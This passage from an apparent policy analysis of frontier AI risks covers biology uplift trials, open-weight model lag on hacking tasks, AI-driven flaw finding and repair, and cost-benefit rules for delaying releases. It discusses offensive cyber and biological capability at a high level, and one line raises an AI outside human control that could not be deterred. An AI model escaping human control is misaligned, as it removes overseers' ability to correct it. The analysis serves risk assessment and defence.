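The limiting step in making a biological weapon may be practical laboratory skill, which people learn mostly by doing. If so, a model could answer virology questions very well and still add little to what a novice can do.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial to find out (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The researchers let 77 of them use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The people who judged the results did not know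 which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Nine successes are too few to measure the models' effect, so this does not show that the models were useless. The result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

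Uplift looks much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices written questions, programming and other screen-based work from eight biology benchmarks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Together, the two studies suggest that AI helps novices a great deal with knowledge and planning but much less with hands-on work.

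The laboratory trial is already dated, because it used models that are now well over a year old. Graders credited Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 with 15 working days, which suggests that uplift has grown since then, although the figure depends on their judgement. Officials also have reason to act on weaker evidence here than for ransom attacks, because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people.

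### Choosing the evidence

Each kind of evidence fits a different part of the analysis.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whether a model has a particular skill, and how it compares with other models | Whether anyone could turn the skill into an attack |
| Simulated attack | Whether a model can carry out many steps in a row without help | People who fight back, and the untidiness of real systems |
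| Controlled trial with people | How much more people achieve with the model than without it | The newest models, because trials are slow |
| Classified test | Whether a model threatens a particular real system, or gives a known enemy something new | Any check by outsiders |

Which kind of test an assessor can complete in time depends largely on the money and labour it takes. AISI paid roughly $85 for a full-length simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.6, while the biology trial took up to 24,000 hours of participants' time. A sensible order is to run benchmarks on every new model, simulate attacks with the models that stand out, and save trials for cases where people's own skill seems to be the limiting factor.

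Trials also help analysts interpret the cheaper tests. If AI makes novices four times as accurate in on-screen tests but only 1.4 times as successful in the laboratory, a large jump on a biology benchmark is less alarming than it first appears. That gap will not last if models get better at guiding people through practical work, for example by watching them through a camera, so researchers need to repeat the trials.

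Testers doing classified work, such as those at the NSA, can use copies of real government systems and secret knowledge of what a rival can already do, neither of which belongs in a public benchmark. But this secrecy also means that few people can spot a mistake in their tests, so it may go uncorrected.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anthropic could limit who used Mythos Preview, but nobody can control who uses an open-weight model once it is released. The time until an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview's ability is therefore a useful estimate of how long defenders have to prepare.

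AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag by finding the closed model that an open one most resembles and comparing their release dates. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short hacking tasks. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Epoch AI compares scores on its indexes. Its list of research on *Open-weight models* includes estimates of the general lag, and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* covers hacking. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks.

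| Source | Ability | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Various, public tests | Undated | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Various, private tests | Undated | 8–10 |
| AISI | Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 |
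| Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 |

Open-weight models look closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones, but the public questions may have leaked. The most relevant estimates for a security assessment are of how far these models lag in cyber capabilities, and they centre on about six months.

Mythos Preview provides a check on these figures. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November, performs about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, a model from June. Mythos 5 is modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. An ability that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release widely in April therefore seems to have become available for anyone to download within seven or eight months.

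Attackers also need computers to run the model, but this is a weak obstacle. AISI estimates that the full-length attack that cost $85 with Opus 4.6 would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

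### The defender window

The defender window is the time between learning of a dangerous capability and attackers having it. Defenders finish late if assessment and repairs together take longer than the window:

delay = assessment + repairs − window

Suppose attackers will have the capability in eight months, officials take two months to assess it, and organisations then need nine months to repair their systems. The repairs would be finished after 11 months, three months after attackers get the capability.

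If organisations repair systems at a steady rate, they will have done six of the nine months' work when attackers get the capability, and only a third of the systems will still be vulnerable. They should therefore repair systems in hospitals and power stations before then. Starting repairs on the first day, during the assessment, would cut the delay from three months to one. Much of this early work, such as installing overdue security updates, would be worth doing even if the assessment found no new danger.

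The result depends heavily on the lag. If attackers get the capability after five months instead of eight, defenders are six months late, and two-thirds of the systems are vulnerable when the attacks begin. A planner should do the calculation with a short lag as well as a likely one.

The real position is worse for two reasons. Publishing a repair can reveal the flaw to attackers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Models also keep getting better at hacking. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two leading models beat that trend. At the estimated rate, the tasks would become about five times as long during the 11 months that assessment and repairs take. Defenders who prepare only for the model in the original report would therefore face a much stronger one by the time they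 finish.

### Mosca's inequality for encryption

Encryption needs a different calculation because attackers can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until somebody finds a way to read them. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a rule for this while studying the threat from quantum computers. Data is at risk if

x + y > z

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long it will take to move to new encryption, and z is how long it will be until somebody can break the old kind.

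Suppose medical records must stay secret for 10 years, a health service needs five years to change its encryption, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in 12 years. A record sent with the old encryption at the end of year five must stay secret until year 15, but an attacker who kept a copy can read it from year 12, so it is exposed for three years. Records sent before the end of year two are safe because they no longer need to be secret by year 12.

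The service can avoid the problem by finishing in two years instead of five. If it can't, it should move its most sensitive and longest-lived records first.

An AI breakthrough can suddenly shorten z, the time until attackers can break the encryption. If a new method of attack cuts it from 12 years to four, attackers can read the last records sent with the old encryption as soon as they are sent, so those records are exposed for all 10 years that they need to stay secret. Even an instant change of encryption would leave today's records exposed for six years, since attackers may already have copies. Changing encryption protects only future messages, so the health service also has to plan for old ones becoming readable.

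Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update, are easier to protect. They usually don't have to keep anything secret, so the main thing is to replace them before anyone can break them. But an attacker who can forge the signature on an update may be able to install harmful software on millions of machines, so replacing signatures too late could lead to damage much faster than a leak of old records would.

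Nobody knows z in advance, but an organisation can measure x and y, and it needs at least x + y years of warning. For the health service this is 15 years, far more than any AI company is likely to give.

### Could one breakthrough upset the strategic balance?

A breakthrough could also change the balance of power between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that it might give one state lasting control over the others. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

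One argument is that an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work would speed up every kind of military research. The state that controlled it could surprise its rivals with new weapons. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's power and communications would give the state "subnuclear dominance", the ability to overpower rivals without disabling their nuclear forces. A method of finding hidden missile submarines might go further and contribute to a "strategic monopoly", in which rivals could no longer retaliate at all. States that feared this outcome might attack while they still could.

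Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. If a rival seemed likely to gain dominance through an AI project, a state could disrupt the training with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

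The five-step analysis shows a weakness in the argument. For many weapons, the limiting step is building and deploying them, and a better design does not remove that step. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by three researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. An attacker that needed a network of new sensors across the oceans would also face delays.

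An attack on nuclear forces also has to succeed almost completely. If a state has ten submarines at sea and its rival has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the rival has only a 35% chance of finding all ten. The chances may not be independent, because a method that reveals one submarine could reveal them all, but a state that relied on this without a realistic test would be taking an enormous risk.

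A lead of a few months may also be too short for a state to turn into weapons before a rival builds a comparable AI. But a state that kept its best model secret and used it to build the next one might pull further ahead, and outsiders could not tell this from the lags between published models.

Deterrence by sabotage also has problems. AI capability rises gradually inside buildings that look the same from outside, so it is harder to detect than a nuclear test, which seismometers can pick up from the other side of the world. Rivals may disagree about how far a project has advanced, and a false alarm could lead one of them to bomb a data centre. Sabotage might not work either, because the methods and any copies of the model stored elsewhere would survive. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement needs care, and propose agreed steps of escalation, openness about data centres, and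 sites far from cities. These measures would make a misunderstanding less likely and less deadly, but states would still have to agree on how much capability is too much.

The Los Alamos researchers are more doubtful about deterrence in general. They think deterrence could survive some AI breakthroughs if the United States kept many ways to respond to an attack, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They also warn that an AI outside human control might be impossible to deter because its goals would differ from people's.

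The argument is most convincing for cyberweapons and for AI that improves AI, where an attacker has little to build. Reports of advances in those two fields deserve a strategic assessment. A rise in a model's general ability is much weaker evidence of danger to the nuclear balance, unless an analyst can name the weapon and show that AI removes its limiting step.

### Studying the technical environment

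Examining one threat at a time can miss threats nobody has thought of. The Los Alamos paper therefore recommends also studying how AI changes the conditions in which people create threats, such as how fast science moves and how much an attempt at a discovery costs. The researchers argue that it is often easier to warn of a whole class of threats than to work out how somebody would produce a particular one.

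The first example is speed. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in predicting the shapes of the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that pace, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved within a few years. Defence planners who assumed steady progress would have been wrong by half a century. The comparison overstates AI's effect a little, because scientific progress was never steady, but even a much more cautious forecast would have failed to predict AlphaFold.

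The paper's second example is cost. Six mathematicians looking for a new way to break a code might each earn $20,000 a month and, if they were very efficient, produce one promising idea a year. That idea would cost $1.44 million. The paper estimates that AI agents can generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, the mathematicians' salaries would pay for 4.8 million attempts. The AI search would therefore be better value even if each attempt were a million times less likely to succeed than the team's idea.

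This works only for problems whose answers are easy to check. A computer can test a code-breaking method in moments, but somebody has to build and fire a new missile to learn whether it works. An analyst can therefore list the security problems that are easy to check in this way and expect surprises there first. The paper named code-breaking as one of them in November 2025. Thirteen months later, US officials confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption.

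The researchers want the United States to run such searches itself, on a large scale, because no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents might find. This would give defenders earlier warning, but it would also create dangerous knowledge that could leak, and rivals might mistake the searches for a weapons programme. The case for searching is strongest where defenders can fix whatever the searches find.

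A warning about a class of threats is rarely specific enough to show what needs repair. In 2025, such a warning could have justified designing computer systems so that their owners could replace the encryption quickly, but the owners would have needed the specific discovery to know which algorithm to replace first.

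## Estimating the benefits and weighing them against the risks

Before officials restrict a new model, they should estimate the benefits people would lose as carefully as they estimate the harm. An estimate that breaks an attack into steps but describes the benefit only as "advances in medicine" is of little use.

### How to estimate a benefit

An analyst should measure a model's benefit, like its uplift, against the tools people already have. If programmers already save 20 hours a month with an older model and would save 25 with the new one, the new model's benefit is five hours a month. The analyst then works out who gains those hours, how soon, and whether a delay would eliminate the gain or only postpone it.

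Suppose a new model could save two million programmers five more hours each per month, and an hour of their time is worth $40. The time saved would be worth $400 million a month. A 30-day delay in releasing the model would cost the full $400 million if it pushed everyone's start back by a month, but $200 million if only half of them would have used the model in its first month and the rest would start later regardless of the release date.

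Delay reduces some benefits much more than others. A proof in pure mathematics is usually worth about as much a month later, but a treatment delayed by a month comes too late for patients who die in that month.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Cybersecurity needs a separate estimate because attackers and defenders use the same ability to find software flaws. When a defender's model finds a flaw, users are no safer until someone writes a fix and they install it. In the meantime, an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw.

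The best public figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026. Selected organisations use its Mythos models to look for flaws in their own software, and Anthropic scans open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. On the dashboard where it counts the open-source results, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

- Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws.
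- Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real.
- Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, most of them without an independent check.
- Maintainers had released repairs for 629 flaws.

Maintainers had therefore repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May the share was 6% (97 of 1,596), according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The share doubled, but the number of unrepaired reported flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of those reports were only weeks old, and others were mistaken or described flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

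Critics use a lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs, with just 15 new ones since September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), VulnCheck counted entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products, so the programme's total is probably much higher.

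Companies repair their own code much faster than volunteers do. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of them, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 combined, and SecurityWeek reports that Google used its own Gemini model to do so. Such numbers were far smaller a year earlier, when Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its repair tool, CodeMender, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months.

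In October 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes 948 flaws that would let someone with limited access take full control of a machine, and reports that the model wrote a proposed repair for each. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that after ten days the kernel's developers had incorporated repairs for 61, partly through their independent work. The run cost about $1,279 per flaw, down from about $3,100 in a similar run in July. Attackers with a comparable model would benefit from the same fall in cost.

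| Programme | Period | Flaws found or reported | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's CodeMender | Six months to October 2025 | Not published | 72 |
| Firefox, with Mythos Preview | One release, April 2026 | At least 271 | 271 |
| Chrome, with Gemini | Two releases, mid-2026 | Not published | 1,072 |
| Anthropic's open-source scanning | To 2 November 2026 | 5,087 reported | 629 |
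| OpenAI's Linux run | October 2026 | 948 | 61 after ten days |

There are now too few people to check and repair flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design repairs. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) still described human checking as the bottleneck.

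Poor reports make the shortage worse. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. An analyst who used Claude's ratings would overstate the number of serious flaws by almost 80%.

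Checking findings before reporting them helps. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce every finding, remove duplicates and write fixes before a maintainer sees anything. Cornelißen runs a similar but much smaller scanning service, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. This result is self-reported and covers 15 projects, but it fits the general pattern.

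### How much of this the new model added

Older models might have found some of these flaws too, and Firefox allows a rough comparison. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mythos Preview found 271, about 12 times as many, but Mozilla had also built much better software for directing the models and filtering their results. Some of the gain came from that software, and running both models through it with the same budget would show how much.

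Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Google's results with Gemini show at least that a company can repair flaws on this scale without Mythos.

Other people may also find a flaw at about the same time. The October update to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. One security company found it with an OpenAI model, and another, Wiz, found it independently. PHP's maintainers would have received Wiz's report anyway, so the first discovery gained them at most some time. VulnCheck counts 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger and suspects that others often find a flaw first while it waits for attention.

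To compare repairs with other benefits, an analyst has to estimate what the repairs are worth. If attackers would have exploited 1% of Anthropic's 629 repaired flaws, at an average cost of $20 million per exploited flaw, the repairs are worth about $126 million. If they would have exploited 0.1%, the repairs are worth about $12.6 million. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But successful repairs would also keep that number low, so it doesn't show which percentage is right.

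### Measured and promised gains

The benefits of AI have been measured better in breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each X-ray for risk, marked suspicious areas and sent most of the low-risk images to a single radiologist. Kristina Lång's team at Lund University reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. With AI, they also did 44% fewer readings, and the false-positive rate was about the same.

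Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not necessarily save lives. The team therefore also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings. In 2026 it reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

If a programme screens a million women a year, each month's delay in adopting this mammogram-reading AI means radiologists miss about 117 cancers they could have found. These cancers don't belong in the estimate for a restriction on general-purpose frontier models, because the AI was specialised software that such a restriction would not have delayed. An analyst should include only the benefits that the restriction would block.

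The estimate should list promised benefits separately from those already achieved. Anthropic expects important software to become far more secure. This is plausible, but the company gives no date or number. Spending is also easy to mistake for a result. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in free use of its models for open-source security, but the benefit will depend on what people repair with it. *Expanding Project Glasswing* promises to move Anthropic's support steadily from finding flaws towards repairing them, and counting the repairs can show whether this works.

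### The break-even calculation

Suppose a 30-day delay would forgo $200 million of benefit, and officials fear an attack that would do $50 billion of damage. The delay pays only if

reduction in the chance of harm > cost of delay / size of harm = $200 million / $50 billion = 0.4 percentage points

Cutting the chance of an attack from 2% to 1.5% would justify the 30-day delay, but cutting it only to 1.8% would not. The case for delay depends on how much it changes the risk, and even if a model is very dangerous, waiting 30 days may make no difference. If nobody repairs anything in that time, the attack may just come 30 days later.

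Defenders vary widely in how much they can do in that time. Every 30 days between late May and early November, open-source maintainers across hundreds of projects repaired an average of 97 flaws that Anthropic had reported. Mozilla repaired more than four times as many in a single browser in one month. A delay is therefore more useful when the software at risk belongs to an organisation with staff ready to work on it.

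### Changing the assumptions

If we now assume that the delay would lower the chance of the attack by 0.6 percentage points, the protection is worth $300 million, which is $100 million more than the delay costs. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this result.

| Assumption | Fall in the chance of harm | Value of protection | Cost of delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.6 points | $300 million | $200 million | $100 million |
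| A competitor releases an equal model after ten days, and everyone uses it | 0.2 points | $100 million | $67 million | $33 million |
| The same, but only attackers use it | 0.2 points | $100 million | $200 million | −$100 million |
| The delay also holds back defenders | 0.3 points | $150 million | $200 million | −$50 million |
| The harm would be $500 billion | 0.6 points | $3 billion | $200 million | $2.8 billion |

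A delay can still be worthwhile if a competitor will release an equal model anyway, as the second row shows. If everyone can switch to the competitor's model after ten days, the delay protects people for only a third of the time, but users also lose only about a third as much benefit. The company that waited may lose customers for good, which is serious for the company, but for society it is mostly a transfer to the competitor. The case against delaying is much stronger when attackers will use the competitor's model but hospitals or banks won't, perhaps because it comes from abroad or lacks safeguards. The delay then loses most of its protective effect, while hospitals and banks still go without the benefits for the full period.

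In the fourth row, withholding the model from attackers still lowers the chance of harm by 0.6 points, but withholding it from defenders raises that chance by 0.3 points. Giving defenders early access would avoid much of this increase, provided they have enough people to fix the flaws they find.

The calculation cannot guide the decision if the harm is infinite. If a catastrophe would cause $5 trillion of harm, lowering its probability by 0.004 percentage points is enough to justify the delay. If the harm is infinite, any reduction justifies any delay, even a permanent one. Infinite harm would equally justify an immediate release if someone thought that release made the catastrophe slightly less likely.

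A milder version of the problem arises when a disaster ten times as large is one-tenth as likely. A 1% chance of losing $50 billion, a 0.1% chance of losing $500 billion and a 0.01% chance of losing $5 trillion each add $500 million to the expected loss, and so would every further step. An analyst who stops at $50 billion leaves out most of the risk. The economist Martin Weitzman raised this problem for climate change in 2009. One practical answer is to leave the most extreme outcomes out of the sum and set a separate limit on how likely a decision may make them.

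### Rules for deciding

The expected-value rule multiplies each benefit and harm by its probability and adds up the results. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that governments should apply this kind of analysis even to disasters that could end civilisation. For a new AI capability, however, the probabilities are largely guesses, and a precise-looking total can hide that. A break-even calculation partly avoids this problem, because officials only have to judge whether the reduction is above or below 0.4 points. If informed estimates range from 0.01 to 5 points, the calculation has not settled the matter, and officials should say so.

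A precautionary rule deals with such uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Governments adopted a version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) for a strict form where the possible loss is ruin, because anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. If each of 50 releases carries a 1% risk of ruin, the chance of getting through them all is only 61%. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others applied similar reasoning to AI when they signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

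Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, since a patient may die because it left a hospital's software unrepaired. Defenders of precaution can reply that a delay is easier to undo than a release, because a company can end a 30-day delay whenever it likes but can never recall published weights. This is a good reason to start cautiously, but it doesn't help officials decide when to end the delay, and renewing it every month would amount to a ban.

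Other researchers would look only at marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), partly because many warnings about open-weight models had not compared them with what people could already find through a web search. But the baseline rises with each new model. If each of ten models raises the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points over the last one, each looks acceptable, but together they add one percentage point. To catch this, assessors can also compare every model with a fixed baseline, such as what a novice could do at the start of 2025. If the risk is high against the fixed baseline but the marginal risk is low, restricting the newest model would achieve little, and the danger needs some other response.

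That response may be resilience, which means making society harder to hurt instead of keeping models away from people. Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor argue for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), on the grounds that attempts to stop a capability from spreading fail completely once someone gets round them. The evidence on open-weight models supports them, since a restriction on a closed model seems to gain only about half a year. Mozilla's experience with Firefox supports them too. Before Mythos Preview existed, Mozilla redesigned part of the browser to block a whole family of attacks, and its engineers later watched the model try that route many times without success.

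The main objection is that resilience takes time to build, and some harms will come sooner. Maintainers have repaired only 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, even though the effort has money and publicity. A new disease could spread around the world long before factories produce a vaccine. Advocates of resilience can fairly answer that restrictions are temporary, so somebody has to build the defences anyway. But this supports combining restrictions with resilience, and using any delay to build the defences.

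The best rule seems to depend on the harm. Most software flaws do limited damage and can be repaired, so the response to them should rely mainly on break-even calculations and resilience. The case for precaution is much stronger in biology, where one successful attack could kill millions and defences take far longer to build than an attack.

### Who does the weighing

The people who make these estimates usually have a stake in the result. A security agency focuses on threats and takes the blame when an attack succeeds, but hardly anyone blames it for delaying a product. Critics of drug regulators have long described the same problem, because the victims of a harmful drug can be identified, while people who die waiting for a good one rarely know that it existed. An agency can therefore overestimate risk without anyone acting in bad faith.

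Developers earn money from releasing models, so they have reason to inflate the benefits of release. They may also gain from exaggerating the danger, because a model that seems too powerful to release is good advertising. VulnCheck wondered whether Project Glasswing was partly marketing. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck has its own interest, since it sells data about vulnerabilities and ended its criticism with an advertisement for its products. Anthropic and VulnCheck each preferred the count of Project Glasswing's repairs that suited its case.

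Future beneficiaries usually take no part in the discussion. A patient who will need a new drug in 2032 doesn't know it yet, so they can't write to a minister or hire a lobbyist. The same is true of people whom a future attack would hurt, so this bias can favour either release or restriction. It favours whoever can describe their losses today, often established companies and agencies.

Governments could have separate offices estimate the benefits and the harms, for example a health ministry and a security agency, using the same period and the same comparison with existing tools. Both should write down figures that somebody can check a year later. If a developer's past forecasts of benefit were twice what users gained, officials can halve the next one, and they can correct an agency's forecasts of harm in the same way. Harm is harder to check, because if no attack comes, the agency may have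 been wrong or its precautions may have worked.

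## Deciding who may use a new model, and when

Once a developer and officials have estimated a new model's risks and benefits, someone has to decide who can use it first. From April to September 2026, the US government and the leading AI companies tried most of the options between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it to nobody.

### The options, from lightest to heaviest

| Option | What it protects | What it costs | Can it be reversed? |
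|---|---|---|---|
| Release with safeguards | The public, from most casual misuse | Filters also block some legitimate requests | Yes, except for what users have already done with the model |
| Staged release, with a weaker version or fewer users first | The public, from problems that appear only in use | Some people wait longer | Yes, at each stage |
| Trusted access | Systems that vetted defenders can repair before attackers have the ability | Everyone else waits, including small organisations that need help | Yes, and it is easy to widen |
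| Government review first | The public, from dangers the developer missed or played down | Delay, and a risk that details of the model leak from government computers | Yes |
| Export control | National security, from foreign armies and intelligence services | Allies and foreign employees lose access | Legally yes, but foreign customers may not come back |
| No release | Everyone, from misuse by outsiders | All the public benefit | Yes |

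The last column applies to models that a company runs on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model has to take every precaution before publishing it.

Safeguards inconvenience many honest users because malicious requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 99% of the malicious requests and 2% of the legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it stops 99 malicious ones and almost 20,000 legitimate ones, or about 200 legitimate requests for each malicious one. A company can reduce the inconvenience by passing blocked requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers when a filter stops Fable 5 from answering.

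OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text, so in February it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two young researchers had already published a replica of the full model in August, so withholding the original until November protected very little. Leading models are far more expensive to copy now, but open-weight developers still catch up in about six months, which limits how long each stage of a release is worth maintaining.

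Export control is an imprecise way to regulate software that people use over the internet. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when that person is in an American office, so a company that wants to comply has to know every user's nationality.

A model can do damage through internal use even if its developer never releases it, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Companies do sometimes hold models back. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026.

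A sensible starting point is the least restrictive option that denies attackers help with the step that most limits them. The restriction should expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. Otherwise, a restriction meant to be temporary may stay in place because no official wants the blame for lifting it.

### Project Glasswing and the CAISI agreements

Anthropic chose trusted access for Mythos Preview in April. Under Project Glasswing, it limited the model to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic selected the organisations itself and wanted them to repair their software before attackers had a comparable model.

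An access list of 200 organisations can protect many more if it includes companies whose software many others use. When Cisco uses the model to fix its own products, its customers benefit without needing access themselves. But a hospital whose main supplier is not on the list does not get this benefit, and it may not know enough to ask for access.

Claims Journal (2026) reports that by early May the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to the model. The White House had no legal say in the decision and had published no criteria for who should qualify.

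On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the companies agreed to supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

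The agreements let CAISI see a model early, but they are voluntary. If the testers found something alarming, they would have to persuade the company to wait.

### What section 3 of the order provides

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a second and more secret kind of review. Its text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to create it, with the NSA and CISA acting for the last two. It has four main parts:

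1. **A classified threshold.** Agencies measure models' cyber capabilities through a classified process and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.
2. **Voluntary early access.** A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
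3. **Joint choice of partners.** The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners who get the model early.
4. **No compulsory licence.** Nothing in the section authorises the government to require a licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a company planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. Officials and defenders would then have two months in all before the public release.

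CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 and 34 to assess GLM-5.3, so thirty days may be barely enough for standard tests. That leaves little or no time for a second team to repeat the work.

The section has two large gaps. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone grow a virus. The order also does not specify what happens if reviewers conclude that a model is dangerous.

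The fourth part is weaker than it looks because it limits what officials can do under section 3 but not their powers under other laws. The government used one of those powers ten days after the president signed the order.

### The June suspension

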